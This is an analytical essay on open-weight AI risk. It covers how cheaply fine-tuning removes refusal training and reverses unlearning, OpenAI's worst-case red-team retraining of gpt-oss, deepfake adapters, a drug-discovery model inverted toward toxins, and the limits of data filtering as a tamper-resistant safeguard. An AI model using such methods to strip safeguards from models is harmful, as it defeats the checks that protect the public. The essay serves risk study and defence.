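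Fireworks AI has a commercial interest in making fine-tuning sound easy, but it acknowledges that getting the training data and scoring right is difficult. It says that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, usually takes at least hundreds of verified examples. It says reinforcement learning often works with fewer than 100 problems, but only if the customer has a reliable way to score the model's attempts. The company calls choosing that score "the real skill in post-training today". Its consulting service pairs a customer's experts with its own researchers because, it says, good models need both a team that knows the subject and one that knows training.

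Discussions of misuse often treat these two kinds of knowledge as one. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who run what others have made; skilled developers, who can use LoRA on a single server; professional teams, who can do full fine-tuning; and well-resourced actors, with means similar to those of an AI developer. This mostly ranks people by engineering ability and money, with no obvious place for a trained biologist who cannot program or an excellent programmer who knows no biology. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) has separate ratings for technical sophistication and prior knowledge of the subject, as well as for organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

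Different adaptations need different knowledge. Changing how a model uses abilities it already has may require little knowledge of the subject. Making it better at a hard task than its developer could requires more, since poorly chosen data can make a model worse, as Ye and colleagues found. The objection about expertise is strongest in this second case, but the scarce expertise is in the subject, and renting more chips does not supply it.

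### Waiting for a smaller model

Someone who cannot afford to run or adapt the largest models can wait until a small one is as good. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched what the best models of any kind could do 6 to 12 months earlier.

Small models can get close to large ones on particular tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters that uses 4 billion of them per token. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights take up about 18 gigabytes, so they fit on a gaming graphics card. The model beat NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is 15 times larger, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on a test of using tools in banking. The larger model did better on scientific programming and on a broad exam of expert-level questions.

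The length of the wait depends on the test. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to popular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. The delay also varies by test for open-weight models of any size. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on a general index since January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the delay for cyber capabilities was 6 to 7 months in October. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

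By the time a small model catches up with the leading models' old scores, the leading models will have improved again. That lead matters little if the worry is about a fixed level of ability. If a model is good enough to help with a serious attack today, a model that matches it on a gaming card next year will be good enough too, unless defences have improved by then. In that case, the need for expensive hardware would have delayed the danger by about a year, perhaps somewhat more.

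### Adapting once for everyone

People don't have to wait or learn to fine-tune if someone else publishes the variant they want. Tse and colleagues accept that this weakens their own objection, and conclude that how the four groups interact matters more than any one group alone. The relevant barrier is therefore the one facing the most capable group willing to publish, and what the average user could do alone hardly matters.

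Cost still affects how likely this is, because it determines how many groups could do the work. Suppose that *n* groups are able to make a certain variant, and that each of them, independently, has a probability *p* of making and publishing it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 10% with ten capable groups, 63% with a hundred, and over 99.9% with a thousand. The 1% is invented, and the formula ignores the influence that real groups have on one another, but it shows why both sides have a point. If only ten organisations can adapt a model, a harmful version may well never appear. But every service that makes adaptation easier raises *n*, and publication becomes likely even when *n* is not very large.

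It is harder to estimate who would be willing to publish an adapted model than what it would cost to make one. A government that has built a variant for hacking has good reason to keep it secret. A company that published one would risk its reputation, and a criminal group might earn more by selling access. The groups with the most resources may therefore be among the least likely to publish. Hobbyists and people who oppose restrictions on principle have fewer reasons to hold back, and rented chips and hosted training help them most.

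A downloaded variant of K3 still needs the same servers as the original. A hosting company can spread that cost across many customers, because one copy of the base weights can serve many adapters, and Fireworks AI accepts adapters that customers have trained elsewhere. But those customers then depend again on a company that can see what they are doing and cut them off. People who want to avoid that have to rent or buy the hardware themselves, or settle for a variant of a smaller model.

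## What adaptation can make a model do

In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published Rio 3.5 Open, a language model with 397 billion parameters, and reported that it scored better than some large AI companies' models. IplanRio, the city's computing company, said it had built the model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5. On June 14 Nex-AGI, a laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, said the model was mostly its own Nex-N2-Pro. IplanRio then confirmed that it had blended the two Chinese models (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). Both models' licences allow this, so the dispute was only about IplanRio's failure to credit Nex-AGI.

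Blending models, or *merging*, involves no training. A program goes through two models with the same architecture and takes a weighted average of each pair of matching weights. Nex-AGI's complaint, which the user 00INDEX posted on the software-sharing site GitHub, puts the mixture at about 60% Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen3.5. As tarruda notes in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, a compressed copy of the model, Nex-N2-Pro is itself a variant of Qwen3.5. If *D* is the change that Nex-AGI's training made to Qwen's weights, then

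Rio = 0.6 × (Qwen + D) + 0.4 × Qwen = Qwen + 0.6 × D.

The city had published Alibaba's model with 60% of someone else's fine-tuning added. The merge takes about three operations per weight, or 1.2 trillion in total, about as many as the finished model uses to write a sentence or two.

IplanRio said it chose merging because it required little computing. It had planned a second stage, distillation from a stronger model, and said it had uploaded the merged version by mistake. It apologised on the model page for prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B* and promised to replace the files. The merge only reused abilities that Alibaba and Nex-AGI had already trained. The distillation was supposed to improve on those abilities, for which the city needed a stronger model and computing time for training.

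### Redirecting an ability and adding one

Adaptation can *redirect* an ability a model already has, by changing when the model uses it or for what purpose, or *add* an ability the model lacks. The argument's second premise, that adaptation can turn a model to harmful ends, is much easier to defend for harms that only require redirecting an existing ability.

Suppose a model writes good Portuguese but normally answers in English. Fine-tuning only has to change which language the model picks. In principle, picking one of a hundred equally likely ways to answer takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the model has instead hardly ever seen Portuguese, the training data has to supply the vocabulary and grammar. At the earlier estimate of about 1 bit per token, 10 million tokens contain up to 10 million bits. Real training is far less efficient than the 6.6-bit figure suggests, but the difference between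 selecting an existing ability and learning a new one helps explain why changing 13 numbers could improve a model's mathematics, and why small adapters do badly at absorbing large amounts of new text.

New abilities also require feedback. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, which is 10 attempts when *p* is 10% and 100,000 when *p* is one in 100,000. When *p* is zero, there are no successes to reinforce. Engineers can start with easier problems, give credit for partial solutions, or show the model worked examples, but then they need someone who knows the subject well enough to write them, or a stronger model that can.

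*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. But it also lists adding harmful abilities, along with removing safeguards, among the things users can do to an open-weight model. Adding abilities is limited by the shortages of data and expertise described in the previous section, which redirecting existing ones mostly avoids.

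### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to search for new medicines. When the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked it for a talk on how such AI could be misused, its researchers realised they had never thought about it. To prepare, they took their own software, which normally steers away from toxic molecules, and made it steer towards them. It produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The candidates included known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

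The software already had to predict toxicity in order to avoid toxic molecules, and the same predictions can be used to find them. Other protective tools can also be used to cause harm. A program that finds security holes so that engineers can fix them will also find them for an attacker.

To turn a candidate molecule into a weapon, an attacker would still have to work out how to make it, get the ingredients, produce enough of it without being poisoned, and find a way to deliver it. The toxicity figures were also only predictions, and a search for the most toxic molecules will also pick out those whose toxicity the software overestimates. Nobody physically made any of the molecules, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), published by King's College London, where one of the co-authors works. The list included weapons that states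 have known about for decades, which suggests that a shortage of candidates was never the main obstacle.

The researchers worried that some of the later steps might be too easy. Many companies make molecules to order, and the researchers saw few if any checks to stop a customer from ordering a new, extremely toxic one. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, not that the molecules were toxic. That is a fair reading, and it means the experiment is poor evidence about the danger of chemical attack.

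### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. They retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best internal training methods. They did not publish the retrained weights.

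Further training brought the model's refusals of dangerous requests close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, the team also trained the model to look things up with a web browser and gave it specialist material, some of which a novice would lack the expertise to assemble. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one test, which asks for long written answers about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version did better than the experts, whose score the team put at about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser, which means the training mostly gave access to knowledge that was already in the model or on the web. The retrained model still fell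 short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had seen early on that it was furthest behind them there and had written extra training examples for that skill.

The training did little to improve hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, which take a series of steps to break into. Without hints, every model scored zero on these, including o3, a strong OpenAI model that was available only as a hosted service.

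The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures happened for reasons that had little to do with security, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model at length on such general skills, and training on a few hundred puzzles did not add much.

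How much a model can gain from adaptation therefore depends partly on how much relevant training its developer has already done. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 examples nearly doubled a model's mathematics score because nobody had trained that model to reason at length. OpenAI had already done most of the equivalent training on gpt-oss, so the imagined attacker had less to gain.

Still, one team's failure to add an ability is weak evidence that nobody could. Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might get further, because their training sets were small, their hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their model worked with fairly simple tools. But the attacker they imagined has far more resources than most criminals.

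The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the team's own four biology tests and lost on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or in hacking.

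The retrained gpt-oss was generally better at biology than other open-weight models. It scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests, even when R1 had a browser. But on most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss without a browser. The team concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could already do in biology, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

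That comparison was lopsided because the team retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals. If they had also retrained R1 or Moonshot's Kimi K2, gpt-oss would probably have stood out less, so the imbalance supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. But the study didn't test how dangerous the other models could become, which makes it much less informative about open-weight models as a group. The tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and OpenAI was judging a model that it wanted to release. The scores are also for the models of mid-2025, and newer ones start from a higher level.

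### Image models that imitate real people

An image model can already draw convincing faces, bodies and lighting, but its training data may not include any pictures of a particular private person. Adapting it to imitate her adds her appearance, but this is very little information compared with everything else the model needs to produce a realistic picture. The difference between redirecting a model's existing abilities and adding new ones is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much the model still has to learn.

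Adaptation makes it very easy to produce *deepfakes*, realistic fake images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. The first appeared in November 2022, and by about the end of 2024 people had downloaded these variants some 14.9 million times. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Many creators wrote that they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and an online tutorial advertised that training takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The study didn't test either figure, but there probably wouldn't be so many variants if making one were difficult.

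Hawkins and colleagues checked thousands of variants of two popular model families by hand and found about 2,000 that imitated real people. Of those, 96% depicted women. Not all of the women were famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" variants also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The number of variants meant for making sexual images is less certain. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy", and some descriptions were explicit about the purpose. But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on its pages, which gave creators a reason to hide what a variant was for. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since a person may download fifty variants and never use them, or make thousands of images with one.

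The study also shows that a small number of people can supply a large audience. The "Celebrity" variants were uploaded by 2,804 accounts, with an average of roughly 5,300 downloads per account. One account uploaded 975 variants, and about half of the accounts uploaded just one.

Better base models seem to have increased the supply. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the Flux adapters that the researchers examined on Civitai imitated real people. The timing fits their explanation that Flux produced better images and was cheap to customise, although the site may also have been growing for other reasons.

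Deepfakes are the clearest case in which cheap adaptation was enough to cause harm, because the image does harm as soon as somebody shares it. Injuring anyone with the drug-discovery software's output would still have required several difficult steps.

### Text models adapted for crime

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and they cite research that identified variants made for malicious tasks. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic sexual images of children. Harm from the text variants is much harder to determine than harm from the image models, because investigators can often examine the images themselves.

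Counting variants is a poor way to learn how people use them. Someone may download a model that doesn't refuse requests because they want to write violent fiction, test their own company's security, or avoid refusals they find annoying. Nobody can tell these users from criminals, because no provider monitors how a downloaded model is used. Casper and colleagues describe this lack of visibility as a problem for studying the risks and benefits of open-weight models in general.

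Even a proven crime would rarely show whether the criminal used an adapted model. A fraudulent email looks the same whichever model wrote it, and the writer may not have needed an adapted one, since a polite request to confirm a bank transfer is ordinary business writing. In the hacking tests that Wallace and colleagues ran, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT since 2023, but a seller can offer such a product without training a model, by giving an existing one a new name and some hidden instructions.

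An investigator trying to show that a crime depended on an adapted model would have to know which model the criminal used, what the original model would have refused or failed to do, and whether another tool would have worked as well. Such well-documented cases would be rare even if adapted text models were causing a great deal of harm, so their absence is not good evidence of safety. The number of variants is good evidence that people make and want adapted models, but weak evidence of harm.

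### Why a model can become more capable after its release

The weights in a downloaded file never change, but people keep finding better ways to use and adapt them. A useful definition of what a model can do at a given time is

ability at time *t* = the best result that any method known at time *t* can get from the weights.

Methods of adapting a model include prompts, tools, training data and ways of fine-tuning. New methods appear and the old ones remain available, so the best result anyone can get from a given model can rise but not fall. A test before release covers only some of the methods known at the time, so it can give only a minimum estimate of what the model can be made to do.

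The s1 experiment, for example, used training data from a Gemini model that came out after Qwen2.5, so Alibaba could not have tried the same thing before releasing Qwen2.5. Better software around a model can also improve its results without changing the weights, as when TrainExplorer improved GLM-5.2's results by splitting the work between several agents. Wallace and colleagues had listed this approach among those that might have made their version of gpt-oss better at hacking.

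Rio's model may be another example, though the evidence is weaker. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, a copy of the city's original page, gives the model an estimated 1,533 points on GDPval, a test based on professional work, against 1,200 for Qwen3.5. The two scored the same on a test of using software tools. These are the city's own figures, and because of the mix-up over the files, it is unclear which version of the model they describe.

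Cheaper computing also helps, because users can afford to let a model make more attempts at a task. Extrapolating from fewer attempts, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. But repetition only works where failure has no consequences, such as when searching published code for flaws. On a company's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

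A test result therefore applies to a certain attacker at a certain time. Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker's skills, money and time before they run a test, because otherwise nobody can say which threats the result rules out. He also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. For open-weight models, time is the hardest of the three to specify, because an attacker can keep the files for years and try every new method on them.

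These later gains have limits. Better prompts and small datasets mostly draw out abilities a model already has, and they help less once those abilities are in full use. Further improvement then requires a lot of new data and computation, and at some point it becomes easier to start from a newer model. Later gains matter most for a model that is already close to a dangerous level of ability when it is released. The company behind a hosted model can retest it whenever a new method appears and restrict it if necessary, but a company that publishes weights has to allow in advance for the unknown effects of methods nobody has invented yet.

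## Why built-in safeguards rarely survive further training

Whoever runs a downloaded model chooses the software around it, so they can leave out safeguards such as filters. Developers still have good reasons to publish filters with their models. Filters can prevent accidents, stop unskilled people from misusing a model, and give other companies something to build into their products, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

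Safeguards trained into a model's weights are copied along with them. But fine-tuning can change any weight, so it can undo those safeguards. A safeguard's *tamper resistance* is how much further training it withstands before it fails. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, the most familiar safeguard, has very low tamper resistance.

### Refusals

Pretraining gives a model whatever knowledge its data contains, including dangerous knowledge. Developers then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals. This changes when the model uses its knowledge, but nothing in the process removes that knowledge, so a little more fine-tuning can reverse the change.

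In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM tested how much further training it takes to undo the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the work, reports that training on ten harmful examples was enough to make both models answer most harmful requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training cost less than $0.20. The models also complied with kinds of requests that the examples had not covered, such as writing malicious software. Because ten examples can't teach a model to program, the researchers concluded that the training had mostly removed a restraint on abilities the models already had.

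Customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, only through OpenAI's service. Checking their data for harmful content would not have been enough to protect the model, because the researchers got similar results with data that moderation tools did not flag. Stanford HAI therefore warned that a hosted model with a fine-tuning service carries risks much closer to those of an open-weight model.

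Larger models cost only a little more to change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200.

These are old models, and refusals have become somewhat harder to get around by clever wording. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the developer-reported success rate of such attacks had been falling slightly, though attackers who got ten tries still succeeded about half the time. But resistance to clever wording does not protect a model from someone who can change its weights. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers easily removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals.

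### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. The same researchers fine-tuned the two models on popular, harmless datasets that people use to improve a model's general abilities. The models then answered harmful requests more often than before, although the increase was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

Built-in safeguards may be lost because fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights only to lower the loss on the training examples. If none of those examples contains a refusal, nothing protects the weights that produce refusals. Examples in which the model always helps may even push it towards helping with everything.

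A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions can therefore make it less safe without noticing. The original developer's safety tests don't apply to the adapted model, so the company would have to repeat them after every round of fine-tuning.

### Unlearning

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it, so researchers have tried to remove the knowledge. *Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model lose what it knows about a chosen subject while keeping the rest. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model so that the numbers it computes internally are scrambled when it processes text on that subject, while other text is processed as before.

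A model can do very badly on a subject after unlearning and still relearn it almost at once. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. The UK AI Security Institute also says this can be done in minutes with dozens of examples. These findings suggest that unlearning mostly blocks access to the knowledge rather than erasing it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw the same thing in an experiment that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared a model treated with RMU with models that had seen little medical text during training. Before any fine-tuning, the RMU model was by far the worst at predicting medical text, but once fine-tuning began, it caught up with an ordinary model sooner than the others did. The safeguard that looks strongest in a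 test at release can therefore be the easiest to undo with further training.

### Training against tampering

Some researchers try to make unlearning last by repeatedly simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights so that it achieves less. These researchers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other teams attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues. This is likely because the researchers train against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

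Several hundred steps is very little training. In the largest such test described below, 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens, so 300 steps would cover about 9 million. That is slightly fewer than were used in the fine-tuning run priced earlier at $10 to $20 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents on the subject before pretraining. This makes the attacker's task harder, because the attacker has to add an ability instead of redirecting one the model already has.

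The best-known test of this idea is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tried to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the team built a filter with two stages:

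1. A simple program searches every document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to raise suspicion, and the program keeps them.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. The filter drops those that score above a set threshold.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped this stage and dropped everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. That takes less computation and misses less, but it also removes a lot of harmless text about biology.

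The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, with the same architecture and amount of training. It tested them on a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, which are harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer from the filtering.

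Next, the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly broke an unlearning-style defence, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, presumably because the articles didn't contain it.

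The team also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess better.

### What filtering doesn't cover

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding an unlearning-style defence reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

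Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person can find it without the model. But knowing what to search for and which results to trust takes expertise, and a model with no background in a subject may be as bad at this as a human novice. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested this in large models. For a hosted model, the weakness can be useful, because the provider can keep sensitive material in a separate database and give only trusted customers access to it.

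Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it works for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for simple behaviour such as writing abuse, or for narrow scientific topics. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, without learning from specialist documents. Hacking is difficult to filter out because attackers and programmers need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would probably make the model worse at programming, one of its most valuable uses.

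Filtering is also harder for larger models. A leading developer has to filter trillions of tokens in many languages, and an English word list will miss a paper in another language. Larger models also learn more from each example, so they might learn more than a small model would from a few missed documents. If the filter is faulty, the developer may discover this only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

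### Later tests of filtering

A 2026 study by Rathi and Radford eases one of these worries. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. After document filtering, the largest model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. That fraction fell to less than a seven-thousandth when they removed only the words and phrases.

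Their results on tamper resistance were less encouraging. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, and undoing the strictest word-by-word filtering took 13 times as much. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, found a more than tenfold advantage. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show the advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

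*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on specialised biological models, which learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins, and this difference was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model. The team trained each model only once, and its tests measured scientific prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which had also helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*.

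Researchers also dispute what *Deep Ignorance* showed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and concluded that filtering itself may explain little or none of the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. The new attacks lasted only about 300 steps, so the results don't show how the models would compare after thousands. Rosati and colleagues also proved that missing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They present this as a limit on what anyone can guarantee, and accept that filtering may still be useful.

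The most promising recent result comes from adding a second method to filtering. Each pretraining step normally makes a model slightly better at predicting text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. A model with 113 million parameters then needed three times as much fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. With a billion parameters, it needed 20 times as much. The model also lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but little elsewhere.

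### What a defence can promise

Most of these results are ratios, and a safeguard that is ten or twenty times harder to remove may still be cheap to remove. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* is an example. The rule of thumb for computation gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about 9 hours on one H100. Maiwald and colleagues arrive at a similar figure from the reported running times and put the cost at about $50. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the same rule gives about half a minute of computing with their defence, compared with under two seconds with filtering alone.

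The attack would cost more on a larger model, but nobody has measured how much more. Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical text after fine-tuning on about 0.01% as many tokens as were used to pretrain it. If that share held for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which cost $13 million to $26 million to pretrain, the attack would cost roughly $1,300 to $2,600. This estimate extrapolates from a model about 70 times smaller. That smaller model also still did worse than the unfiltered one on exam questions at that point, so matching it at predicting medical text doesn't mean regaining every medical skill.

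Collecting the training text may be harder for an attacker than paying for computing. The $50 estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and assembling it on a dangerous subject could take expertise that few people have. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. It was a small obstacle for the protein models, because most of the relevant data is public. However, the study of those models also found that leaving out one group of viruses mainly hurt performance on that group, and that the models did not readily compensate with what they had learned about other groups. Restricting access to the most sensitive data could therefore make filtering harder to undo.

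Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only increase the work required. Developers rarely measure how much work their defences add. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

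Making safeguards more expensive to undo still stops people who would have removed one on a whim, and it reduces the number of groups able to restore a missing ability. It no longer helps once one of those groups has published its modified model.

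## What copying costs and why copies cannot be recalled

The argument's third premise is that copying a model costs almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies. Simple arithmetic supports the claim about cost. The claim about recall is also right, but companies have sometimes made leaked files much harder to find, which matters for some kinds of harm.

### Time, storage and bandwidth

File sizes are in bytes, network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits, so

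transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second.

The table applies this to a fast office connection and to an ordinary home one.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 16 bits per weight | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| A file of 1 terabyte | 1,000 GB | 2 hours 13 minutes | 22 hours 13 minutes |
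| Kimi K3, as published | 1,561 GB | 3 hours 28 minutes | 34 hours 41 minutes |

Real transfers take longer if the sender's connection is slow or busy. A developer can limit how much data leaves its computers, which slows a thief but not the people who copy from the thief. Someone who already has the original model needs to download only an adapter to get a new variant. The 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3 would take less than a third of a second to transfer at the faster speed.

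Storage is cheap too. If disk space costs $30 per terabyte, a 140-gigabyte model costs about $4 to store and Kimi K3 about $47. That is less than the $64 Hyperstack charged to run K3 for an hour. People can therefore collect models they can't yet afford to run and wait for the hardware to get cheaper.

Giving a model to thousands of people can be expensive, because many hosting companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded. At 5 cents per gigabyte, ten thousand downloads of a 140-gigabyte file would cost $70,000. This would discourage most hobbyists, but there are ways to avoid the charge.

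### Sharing without a central server

In *peer-to-peer* sharing, the people who download a file also supply it to one another. BitTorrent, the best-known system, divides a file into many small pieces. The person who starts the sharing publishes a short description, called a torrent, that includes a *hash* of each piece. A hash is a number calculated from the data, and changing even one bit of the data gives a different number.

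A BitTorrent program collects the pieces from whoever has them and checks each one against its fingerprint. It also uploads the pieces it has to other users, so they all share the cost of distribution through their ordinary internet connections. The finished copy is identical to the one first shared.

Suppose every holder of a 140-gigabyte model sends it to one new person at a time, at 1 gigabit per second. The number of copies doubles every 19 minutes, so one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, which take just over three hours. Home connections often upload much more slowly, but BitTorrent users can pass on the first pieces before the rest have arrived.

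A court can order a website to stop listing a torrent, but people who already have the torrent's description can keep sharing. Their programs can find each other through a directory spread across the users' own computers, so there is no central machine to switch off. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes in its report on open-weight models that BitTorrent is designed to prevent control by any one party, and that Mistral used it to publish its model Mixtral 8x7B.

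If nobody with a complete copy of a torrent's files stays online, new downloads stall. Many unpopular files disappear this way, but a model that people want is unlikely to.

### What "irreversible" means

While no copies of a model exist outside its developer's control, the developer can keep it closed or publish it at any time. Once a copy is outside that control, anyone who holds it can make more, and the model is fully recalled only if every holder deletes their copies. For this reason, Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

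Copies of an open-weight model remain available regardless of how much harm the model can do. GPT-2 is as impossible to recall as the newest open-weight model, though there is little reason to recall it.

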